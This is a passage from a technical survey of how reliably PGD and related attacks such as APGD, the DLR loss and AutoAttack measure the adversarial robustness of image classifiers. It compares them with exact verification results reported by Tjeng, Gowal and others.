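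The survey is better evidence for PGD as a training method than as a test. Defences with obfuscated gradients can appear to defeat iterative attacks, and several had looked robust for this reason. High PGD accuracy on such a network may mean only that its gradients are useless to the attack. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls adversarial training a solid defence but warns that it gives "no guarantees", since adversarial examples may remain in the perturbation ball.

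Later papers often describe PGD more confidently. Doldo and colleagues call it "one of the defacto methods" for evaluating robustness in computer vision. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses PGD to attack two models that answer questions about pictures, and calls it "the standard benchmark attack for evaluating adversarial defenses". It attributes this status to the argument that PGD is a universal first-order adversary "capable of finding the worst-case perturbation". Mądry and colleagues had conjectured only that other first-order attacks would not do much better, and acknowledged that worse perturbations than those PGD finds might exist.

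## When PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist

PGD can miss adversarial examples because the network's gradients are useless to the attack, or because its logits are so large that the gradients round to zero. The step size may also be too large or too small, or one term of the loss may steer the attack in the wrong direction. PGD accuracy counts every image whose adversarial examples PGD misses as robust, and on some networks it overstates robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

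### Masked gradients

Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training, as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network may have done in its first layer. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients that result from a defence's design.

| Gradients | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | An operation has no useful derivative, or numerical errors make the derivative wrong | Run the operation as usual, but take the derivative of a similar smooth function |
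| Stochastic | Random choices inside the defence change the gradient from run to run | Average the gradient over many random choices |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long computation makes the slopes tiny or huge | Search over different variables, or approximate the derivative |

Thermometer encoding shatters gradients by replacing each colour value with a row of bits that record which thresholds it exceeds. A slight change to a pixel usually flips no bit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 against a version of PGD adapted to the bits. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then lowered it to 30% by replacing the encoding's derivative with that of a smooth function. A network trained with PGD but without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in their tests,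 so the encoding had made the network less robust.

Another ImageNet defence randomly resizes and pads each picture before classifying it. Its designers attacked a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random patterns and lowered accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

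PixelDefend illustrates vanishing gradients. It uses a generative model to replace each input with a nearby image that has a higher probability under the model, and the gradient through this long process is close to zero. The reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% when the attack used an approximate gradient.

These attacks still searched in many small steps, as PGD does. They worked because they had better gradients to follow.

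### Large logits

PGD can also fail on an ordinary network whose gradient exists everywhere. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels gives

$$\nabla L = -\nabla z_y + \sum_{j} p_j \nabla z_j = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y)$$

The second equality holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Each term on the right is the direction that raises a wrong class $i$ relative to the true class $y$, weighted by the probability of class $i$. When the true class has a probability near 1, all the weights are near 0.

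PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm, but the attack fails when the gradient rounds to exactly zero. A wrong class's probability is at most $e^{-(z_y - z_i)}$, where $z_y$ is the true class's logit and $z_i$ is the wrong class's, so it falls exponentially as the gap between them grows. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, stores numbers down to roughly $2^{-127}$, or about $e^{-88}$. If every wrong logit is more than about 88 below the true one, the whole gradient is zero.

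The true class's term in the gradient can disappear much earlier. Its weight is $p_y - 1$, which becomes zero once the true logit leads the others by more than about 17, because single precision then rounds $p_y$ to 1. The gradient still has terms that raise the wrong logits but no longer has one that lowers the true logit.

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant can produce such a lead without changing any decision, because their order stays the same. Croce and Hein tested the reverse on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD. With the original logits, almost every slope was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing by a large enough constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower PGD accuracy, although the network's robust accuracy did not change.

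In their other tests, the network classified 81.30% of untouched images correctly, and PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 78.94% at every step size they tried. With the Carlini–Wagner loss and a step size of a quarter of the budget, PGD lowered it to 40.28%, so the cross-entropy attack had overstated robust accuracy by at least 38 points. The gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss is $\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y$, where $i$ is the wrong class with the highest logit, and it has no probability factor to shrink it.

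### A loss that ignores scale

Rescaling the logits still rescales the Carlini–Wagner loss, so an extreme constant could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR) to rule this out:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit of all and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest, so the loss needs at least three classes. Replacing every logit $z_i$ with $a z_i + b$, where $a$ is positive, leaves the loss unchanged, because $b$ cancels in each difference and $a$ cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when the network is wrong.

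An example with three classes shows the effect of scale. The logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The second and third columns give the values as stored in single precision.

| Logits multiplied by | $p_y - 1$ | Runner-up's probability | Carlini–Wagner loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.335 | 0.245 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | −0.5 |

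The denominator also steers the attack toward points where the runner-up is close to the true class and well ahead of the third class, which is where the decision is about to change. A targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong class, needs a different denominator because with the original the loss would stay at −1 whenever the chosen class ranked third. Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-highest logit with the average of the third and fourth.

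Despite its invariance, DLR is weaker than the Carlini–Wagner loss on some networks. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, PGD with the same step size left 51.99% accuracy with DLR, nearly 12 points more than with the Carlini–Wagner loss. But DLR tends to fail less badly. Croce and Hein compared the two losses on 43 networks, using the strongest attack they had run with each. The Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

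### Step size and Auto-PGD

PGD with a fixed step size uses the same step to explore the ball and to settle on a peak. In the earlier one-pixel example, steps of 0.1 were too short to cross a dip in the loss and too long to settle on the small peak before it.

Doldo and colleagues give a similar explanation for PGD's cycles on the boundary of the ball. If the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the ball, each gradient step moves the attack outwards and clipping moves it back, so it alternates between the two sides of the best position.

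Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven step sizes from a hundredth of the budget to twice the budget. The loss tended to level off below the best value they could reach, whatever the step size. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with long steps and shortens them as the attack proceeds:

1. Set the step size to $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball.
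2. Take signed gradient steps with momentum, so that each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss hasn't improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.
4. After halving, return to the best point so far and continue from there.

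The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If APGD halves the step size at all eight, the final step size is $\epsilon/128$. The user chooses only the number of steps.

APGD's long first steps solve both toy problems that trapped PGD. In the one-pixel example, its first step goes from the origin straight to 1, where the loss is 2 and the input is adversarial. In the two-pixel example, PGD got stuck after starting at $(-0.5, 0.8)$. From the same starting point, APGD moves to $(1, 1)$ and then to $(1, -0.45)$, where the loss is 1.36, above the threshold of 1.

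The benefit is smaller on real networks. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on the 43 networks. Each attack ran for 100 steps from each of five starts. The fixed-step versions used step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, each with and without momentum. The table shows the average accuracy under APGD and under the fixed-step version that was most often strongest, which used momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$.

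| Loss | Fixed step | APGD | Networks where APGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Replacing the fixed step with APGD lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points, so changing the loss is usually the better choice for an evaluator who can improve only one part of standard PGD. These averages combine four datasets and several budgets, which makes them useful for comparing attacks but of little use for judging a particular network. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 44.56%, about a quarter of a point lower than the best fixed step did.

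APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on networks where a step of $2\epsilon$ was best. With cross-entropy, that step beat APGD by up to 7 points. A step of $2\epsilon$ sends every pixel with a nonzero slope to one end of its range, so the attack jumps between corners of the ball and never settles. Croce and Hein liken this to an informed random search and suspect that it works better where a defence has made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps. On most other networks, $2\epsilon$ was the worst of the three step sizes, so a large drop in accuracy after switching to it is a useful hint that the network masks its gradients.

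### Detecting cycles

Doldo and colleagues save computation by stopping a PGD run once it starts to cycle. Their method stores a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and ends the run when a fingerprint repeats or the network misclassifies the perturbed input.

On all twelve networks they tested, this gave exactly the same accuracy as running PGD for 1,000 steps on every image that it failed to break. It reduced the number of steps by about 90% to 96% on eight networks, but by less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, where most failed runs hadn't started to repeat within 1,000 steps.

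Detecting a cycle doesn't get a run out of it, so Doldo and colleagues also tried jumping to a new random point whenever a run began to repeat, with a limit of 500 total steps per image. On seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the jumps lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points and twice left it very slightly higher. Cycling wasted a lot of computation on these networks, but starting again from a new point found few adversarial examples that the cycling runs had missed.

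They also conclude that APGD is often weaker than fixed-step PGD, which contradicts Croce and Hein. Both papers test a CIFAR-10 network from Carmon and colleagues. Their fixed-step results on it are close, at 62.01% and 61.86%, but their APGD results are 69.35% and 61.47% for nominally the same number of steps and starts. This eight-point difference suggests a problem in the setup of one of the APGD runs. The lower figure is the better guide to what APGD can do, because APGD actually found the adversarial examples that produced it.

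### Imbalanced gradients

Even exact gradients of a reasonable size can lead PGD in the wrong direction. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) split the gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss into two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. When the two parts have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel changes. The paper calls the gradients imbalanced if one part dominates and sends the attack in a poor direction.

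They illustrate this with a single pixel that may change by up to 2 in either direction. As the pixel rises from its original value, both logits fall, but the true class's logit falls faster. The loss therefore increases, so PGD moves the pixel to +2, where the network is still correct. At −2 the network would have chosen the wrong class, and an attack that maximized only that class's logit would have moved the pixel there.

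When one part dominates the sum, the sum is still the correct direction for a very small step. The domination misleads the attack when the slopes near the original image poorly predict those elsewhere in the ball, much as curvature misleads FGSM.

Ma and colleagues propose margin decomposition as a remedy. The attack maximises only one of the two parts of the loss for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then maximises the full loss for the rest. It alternates between the two parts from one restart to the next. Within each stage, the step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and shrinks towards zero.

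One cause of imbalance is label smoothing, a common training technique that spreads some of the target probability evenly over the wrong classes. This pushes the wrong classes' logits towards the same value and flattens their slopes, so the true class's term dominates the gradient. Ma and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with and without smoothing and tested both models with perturbations of up to 8/255.

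| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD, smoothed labels | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised the PGD-trained network's PGD accuracy by almost 6 points but did not improve its accuracy under the stronger attack. A researcher who used PGD to compare the networks with and without smoothing would have wrongly reported that smoothing made the network more robust.

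Among 17 published defences, PGD with 100 steps and five restarts overstated robust accuracy most on four: adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, bilateral adversarial training and sensible adversarial training. All four are variants of adversarial training that change the labels or the way the training attack works. Their accuracy was 21 to 28 points lower under the margin decomposition attack than under PGD. Running PGD for much longer, with 400 steps from each of 100 starts, helped little, and accuracy on three of the four was still 16 to 26 points higher than under margin decomposition. On the fourth, bilateral training, the long run left higher accuracy than a 40-step run, which is hard to explain by imbalanced gradients and may be a mistake in the reported results.

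Imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because margin decomposition also takes longer steps than the PGD runs did. Croce and Hein also tested the adversarial interpolation network, and their results separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size. These are the network's accuracies under PGD without momentum, with 100 steps from each of five starts.

| Loss | Step of $\epsilon/4$ | Step of $2\epsilon$ |
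|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.42% | 62.52% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 66.61% | 57.87% |
| DLR | 56.77% | 46.72% |

Longer steps lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points with every loss, and DLR lowered it by about 15 points at either step size. Combining the two lowered accuracy to 46.72%, close to the 45.07% under margin decomposition. Ma and colleagues also ran 20-step PGD with a fixed step size on the four networks, and it fooled them more often when it maximised only the highest wrong logit than when it used the full Carlini–Wagner loss.

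Attacking each wrong class in turn also avoids most of the problem. On all four networks, APGD with the targeted DLR loss came within 2 points of a version of margin decomposition that also tries every class.

### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a network's gradients may be masked. Each is a mismatch between an attack's result and what would have to be true if the attack had found every adversarial example in the ball.

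| Warning sign | Why it points to missed adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one | Its successes lie in the same ball, so the iterative attack missed some |
| An attack without the target's gradients succeeds more often than one with them | Its successes lie in the same ball too |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack fails | The gradient attack missed those images |
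| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images | Any image can then become any other, including one from a different predicted class |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one |

Their survey includes an example of the second sign. Attacks computed on an ordinary PGD-trained network lowered the accuracy of the thermometer-encoded network to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. Comparing the two accuracies shows, without any analysis of the encoding, that the white-box attack missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test images.

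The last sign is weaker than the others if the success rate stays level, because a network could in principle have no adversarial examples between two budgets. A falling success rate, like the one on Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, is conclusive.

### Whether iterative attacks are strictly stronger

The first warning sign matters most for the choice between FGSM and PGD. Athalye and colleagues justify it by calling white-box iterative attacks "strictly stronger than single-step attacks". This is nearly right when the attacker uses the best settings, because PGD can be configured to be identical to FGSM. "Strictly" is too strong, since the two attacks reach the same point when the loss is linear.

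For a single PGD run with fixed settings, the claim is false. In the one-pixel example, nothing was wrong with the gradient, and PGD did worse than FGSM only because its steps were too short. The same weakness probably explains part of the advantage of $2\epsilon$ steps over shorter ones on real networks in the adversarial interpolation results.

In every white-box comparison described so far, PGD reduced accuracy over the whole test set more than FGSM did. If FGSM instead fools the model on more images, PGD must have missed adversarial examples for at least as many images as the difference. Athalye and colleagues say that the iterative attack has probably got stuck in a local optimum. Masked gradients could cause this, but so could a poor step size, too few steps or an unlucky start. Changing these settings takes little effort, so the evaluator should try it before claiming that the gradients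 are masked.

Comparing totals can also hide PGD's failures, because FGSM may break some images that PGD misses even when PGD breaks more overall. Once both attacks have run, comparing their results image by image doesn't require running either one again.

Finding more adversarial examples than FGSM is weak evidence that PGD works, because FGSM may have failed even more badly. On networks that have undergone catastrophic overfitting, for instance, PGD finds far more than FGSM because FGSM hardly works at all. Both attacks fail on a network with vanishing cross-entropy gradients, because FGSM leaves pixels with zero gradient unchanged and PGD leaves them at their random starting values.

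### Why passing the checks proves little

Ma and colleagues applied all five checks to the four networks with the most imbalanced gradients. The table shows their success rates converted to accuracies at 8/255. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at many nearby points.

| Training method | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD | SPSA | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
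| Adversarial interpolation | 76.94% | 72.48% | 89.11% | 75.20% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 77.40% | 68.64% | 88.89% | 71.80% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral | 71.10% | 60.95% | 90.77% | 64.00% | 39.39% |
| Sensible | 72.71% | 59.86% | 90.10% | 62.10% | 39.91% |

All four networks passed every check. PGD succeeded more often than FGSM and both attacks that did not use the target's gradients. With an unlimited perturbation budget, it succeeded on every image. For 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, testing 100,000 random points in the ball around each image found no adversarial examples. PGD accuracy was still 20 to 27 percentage points too high, and possibly more.

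The checks missed the problem because the attacks they compare either fail for the same reason as PGD or are too weak to expose it. FGSM, PGD and SPSA all followed the same loss, which led them in the wrong direction. The transferred examples came from ordinarily trained networks, and such examples rarely fool an adversarially trained one, whether or not its gradients are masked. Random points almost never land in a small region of a space with thousands of dimensions. The test with an unlimited budget shows only that the gradients eventually lead to an error, which may be far outside the ball that the robustness claim covers.

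A small change to a check can reverse its result. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-stage loss from margin decomposition, it reduced accuracy on the adversarial interpolation network to 59.70%, well below the 72.48% left by white-box PGD. It also beat PGD on the feature scattering and sensible networks. Croce and Hein had already found a similar result with a random search that uses only the network's outputs. Their search reduced accuracy to 66.88% on the adversarial interpolation network and 59.12% on the feature scattering network, while PGD with cross-entropy and a step of $\epsilon/4$ left 71.42% and 66.79%, so PGD had failed on both networks by the second warning sign.

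Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs may not identify every case of masking. They also ask for an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. Such an attack can target a cause of masking that no general check covers, but its success depends on the evaluator's skill. If it fails, the accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

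## How far PGD accuracy lies from the exact value

Attacks can only bound robust accuracy from above, and comparing them doesn't show how many adversarial examples they all miss. Finding that out requires a proof that covers every point in the ball. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measures PGD's error directly by comparing such proofs with PGD's results on the same test images for several networks.

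### Bounds from below

A program that tries to prove an image robust is called a verifier. Each proof adds one image to a lower bound, so

$$\text{share of images proven robust} \;\le\; \text{RA}_\epsilon(f) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack}$$

An incomplete verifier computes a region that contains every output the network could produce for inputs within the ball, and usually some that it could not. If the true class wins everywhere in that region, the image is robust. If not, the image may be vulnerable, or the true class may lose only at outputs the network could not produce. The simplest approximation is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each unit separately. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives it a range from −2 to 2 because it does not account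 for the two values being equal. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that incomplete verifiers could guarantee robustness to less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

A complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs. Given enough time, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists for every image, so the two bounds meet. If it runs out of time on some images, those images make up the difference between the bounds.

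### A network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of a ReLU network fits this form already, because each layer computes weighted sums and the budget limits each pixel separately. The ReLU itself, $y = \max(x, 0)$, needs more work. Suppose the verifier has shown that its input $x$ stays between $l$ and $u$ throughout the ball. If $l$ is at least 0, then $y = x$. If $u$ is at most 0, then $y = 0$. The unit is linear either way, and Tjeng and colleagues call it stable. An unstable unit could be on or off, so the program adds a variable $a$ that records which:

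$$y \ge x, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le x - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

The second and third constraints force $y$ to be 0 when $a = 0$, and the first and fourth force $y$ to equal $x$ when $a = 1$. A last condition requires some wrong class to have a higher logit than the true class. Any solution contains the pixel values of an adversarial example, so proving that no solution exists proves that the image is robust.

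With $k$ unstable units there are up to $2^k$ on-off combinations, each a separate linear program. Solvers can discard many combinations at once, but the time still grows exponentially in the worst case. Tighter bounds $l$ and $u$ help because they make more units stable. Tjeng and colleagues compute these bounds with interval arithmetic and use slower, more precise methods only for units not yet shown to be stable.

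Verification time therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on its size. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLU units at a budget of 0.1. One was trained with a certified method, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. It averaged 121 unstable units and 3.5 seconds of verification per image. The other was trained with PGD and averaged 546 unstable units and 136 seconds. At these rates, verifying 10,000 images on the same eight-processor machine would take about ten hours for the first network and 16 days for the second.

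### PGD accuracy and the exact value

Tjeng and colleagues allowed the solver up to 20 minutes per image. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. A single figure in the robust accuracy column means the solver decided every test image.

| Data and budget | Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Robust accuracy | PGD too high by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional | Certified | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
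| MNIST, 0.1 | Two layers of 200 units | PGD | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Small convolutional | Certified | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small convolutional | Certified | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Small convolutional | Certified | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large convolutional | Certified | 98.81% | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 0.11–0.12 |
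| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional | PGD | 99.04% | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 0.11–3.11 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | One layer of 500 units | Certified | 95.82% | 88.49% | 69.19–85.64% | 2.85–19.30 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large convolutional | Certified | 88.84% | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 4.42–4.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small convolutional | Certified | 60.86% | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 1.61–1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | Certified | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 0.77–1.08 |

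PGD accuracy was too high on every network. In the five cases where the exact value is known, the error ranged from 0.27 to 9.76 percentage points. Four of these cases share one architecture and training method, and among them the error grew with the perturbation budget, roughly tripling between budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. The solver also found an adversarial example for every image for which PGD had found one.

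The network with a single layer of 500 units has the widest range, although it is one of the smallest. About 60% of its units were unstable, and the solver ran out of time on 16% of the images. Another verifier, designed for this network's training method, had already proved 372 of the undecided images robust. Proofs from different verifiers can be combined image by image, as attacks can, so adding these raises the lower bound to about 72.9%, which is still almost 13 points below the upper bound.

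Percentage points can make PGD's misses look rarer than they are, because a network may have few vulnerable images. On the small certified network at a budget of 0.1, only 2.49% of the test images were classified correctly before the attack and had an adversarial example in the ball. PGD missed 0.27 of those 2.49 points, or about one vulnerable image in nine. At a budget of 0.4, it missed 43% of the vulnerable images. On the residual CIFAR-10 network, PGD's error is about one point, but the network misclassifies 73% of unperturbed images, which leaves few for an attack to change. PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the vulnerable images on that network.

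### Which adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable MNIST images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example, then ran PGD from a single random start. PGD almost always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the perturbation budget. They had expected this, because fewer starting points are likely to lead to an adversarial example when all the adversarial examples lie near the edge of the ball.

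They also point out that somebody could exploit this weakness by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. The network would appear robust when tested with PGD but would not be.

PGD can miss adversarial examples even with random restarts. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al., 2018) describes a handwritten 8, the 1,365th image of the MNIST test set, for which PGD found no adversarial example within a budget of 0.1, despite taking 200 steps from each of ten random starts. A complete solver found one within the same budget, which the network classified as a 2. The network had been trained for provable robustness at this budget, so even certified training can leave adversarial examples that a long PGD run misses.

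Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a flat slice of the ball that passed through both perturbations, and offered two reasons for the failure. The adversarial examples in this slice occupied only one corner, which PGD could keep missing unless its step size shrank. The gradients over much of the slice also pointed towards a different part of the ball, where the network was still correct, and shorter steps alone would not fix that. Both explanations are plausible, but the slice has only two dimensions while the ball has 784, and PGD could leave the slice.

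### Stronger versions of PGD

Some of the error in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison came from the way they ran PGD. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked three of the same networks with plain PGD and a corrected version, using five random starts for each. The corrected version aimed at the second most likely class where the loss was nearly zero. It also smoothed ReLU's abrupt change of slope when computing gradients, so that inactive units could still influence the attack. Both versions used the same number of gradient computations, 50 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

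| Network | PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | Plain PGD, Lee and Chandrakasan | Corrected PGD | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, large convolutional | 80.30% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81–75.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, small convolutional | 51.77% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80–50.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, residual | 23.48% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40–22.71% |

On the residual network, corrected PGD accuracy came within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound. The solver left 0.31% of the images undecided, so its error relative to the exact value was between 0.15 and 0.46 points. On the MNIST network, running PGD differently and then correcting it removed about two thirds of the original error.

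Lee and Chandrakasan also tested another MNIST network at a budget of 0.4 and found its exact robust accuracy to be 52.40%. Plain PGD measured 54.96% and corrected PGD 54.09%, which is still 1.69 points too high. They conclude that PGD must have other weaknesses or that their corrections could be better. Plain PGD's error of 2.56 points is still far smaller than the 9.76 points Tjeng and colleagues measured at the same budget. Differences between the networks may explain part of this, but the larger figure is probably a poor guide to how much a careful PGD evaluation would miss.

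Gowal and colleagues' longer runs support this. They trained networks so that interval arithmetic alone could prove most of the robust images robust, then compared PGD accuracy with the share of images that a solver could verify. On MNIST, PGD accuracy was at most 0.12 points too high at a budget of 0.1, 0.58 at 0.2, 1.93 at 0.3 and 4.54 at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it was at most 4.89 points too high at 2/255 and 2.73 at 8/255. These are maximum errors because they counted every undecided image as vulnerable. On MNIST, the maximum error rises with the budget even with 2,000 gradients per image.

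### When PGD ranks models wrongly

Exact verification can also test whether PGD accuracy ranks models correctly. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) studied networks whose weights and activations take only two values, apart from weights set to zero. One of these networks had higher verified accuracy than another but lower PGD accuracy, so PGD would have ranked the less robust network first.

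Binarised networks are much easier to verify. Each unit turns on when enough of its inputs match a required on-off pattern, so a verifier can write the network as true-or-false conditions and pass them to a logic solver. Jia and Rinard's solver verified binarised networks 338 to 2,441 times as fast as a leading exact verifier could verify ordinary networks with the same architectures.

Their results also avoid a problem with exact verifiers for ordinary networks, which assume perfectly precise arithmetic even though computers round the results. Jia and Rinard cite work that used this difference to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust. Rounding is unlikely to explain errors of several points in PGD accuracy, but it means these verifiers' proofs apply to an idealised version of each network.

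The misordering shows that PGD can misrank classifiers, but not how often it misranks ordinary ones. Binarised units shatter gradients, as thermometer encoding does, and this may affect two binarised networks to different degrees.

Gowal and colleagues' results include a much smaller reversal on ordinary networks, for a dataset of photographed house numbers at a budget of 0.01. An older method of certified training scored 0.05 percentage points higher than theirs in PGD accuracy but 0.36 points lower in verified accuracy. The verified figures are lower bounds, so the true order is unknown. The PGD lead is about 13 of 26,000 images, which is almost no evidence of which network is more robust.

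### The networks without exact values

The networks with the tightest bounds were mostly trained to be easy to verify, whereas researchers usually report PGD accuracy for networks trained with PGD. Gowal and colleagues compared the two kinds on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Their PGD-trained network kept 96.27% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.88% for the interval-trained network. The solver verified 91.95% for the interval-trained network but could not establish a useful lower bound for the PGD-trained one within the time limit. Based on these two tests, the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 96.27%, so the results don't show that it is less robust.

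The same problem appeared on a reduced-size version of ImageNet at 1/255. PGD accuracy was 29.97% for a PGD-trained network and 9.12% for an interval-trained one, but only the interval-trained network had a useful proven lower bound, 6.13%. Gowal and colleagues had to use interval arithmetic even for that network because a complete solver was too slow.

Networks that are easy to verify may also make PGD look more accurate than it is elsewhere. If every ReLU is stable, the logits are linear throughout the ball, so gradients reliably guide the attack. Only 2.5% of the units in Tjeng and colleagues' small certified network were unstable at a budget of 0.1, compared with 11.4% in the PGD-trained network of the same design. PGD may therefore miss more on networks that solvers can't handle, but confirming this would require better lower bounds.

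Tjeng and colleagues report an exact result for only one PGD-trained network, which has 400 ReLU units and was tested on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. They had added a penalty on its first-layer weights, and they report that sparser weights make verification easier. PGD accuracy on this network was 0.71 points above the exact value. The small gap is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the far larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained. The strongest attacks described so far leave that network with about 44% accuracy, and the comparisons here provide no lower bound on its exact accuracy. These comparisons appeared between 2017 and 2020, and solvers may have become faster since then.

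## AutoAttack and what PGD accuracy is still used for

Where exact verification is too slow, researchers must rely on upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein argued in 2020 that many published bounds were too high because most papers had used only PGD or weaker versions of it, such as FGSM. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

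### The four attacks

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss, adjusting its own step size | 1 run of 100 steps | The most common loss, and the strongest choice against networks with random components |
| APGD with the targeted logit-ratio loss | Aims at one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps | Large logits can't mask this loss |
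| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps | It has a different goal from PGD and often works despite masked gradients |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and looks only at the network's outputs | 5,000 queries | It needs no gradients |

FAB (the fast adaptive boundary attack) tries to find the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, instead of searching within a fixed budget. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class by a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on that surface. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the perturbation fits within the budget. A version of FAB that considers all the wrong classes at once needs a separate gradient for every logit, which takes too much time and memory on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so Croce and Hein use the targeted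 version with nine target classes.

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. On datasets with more classes, the two targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits for the original image, so they can miss an adversarial example that the model would classify as some other class.

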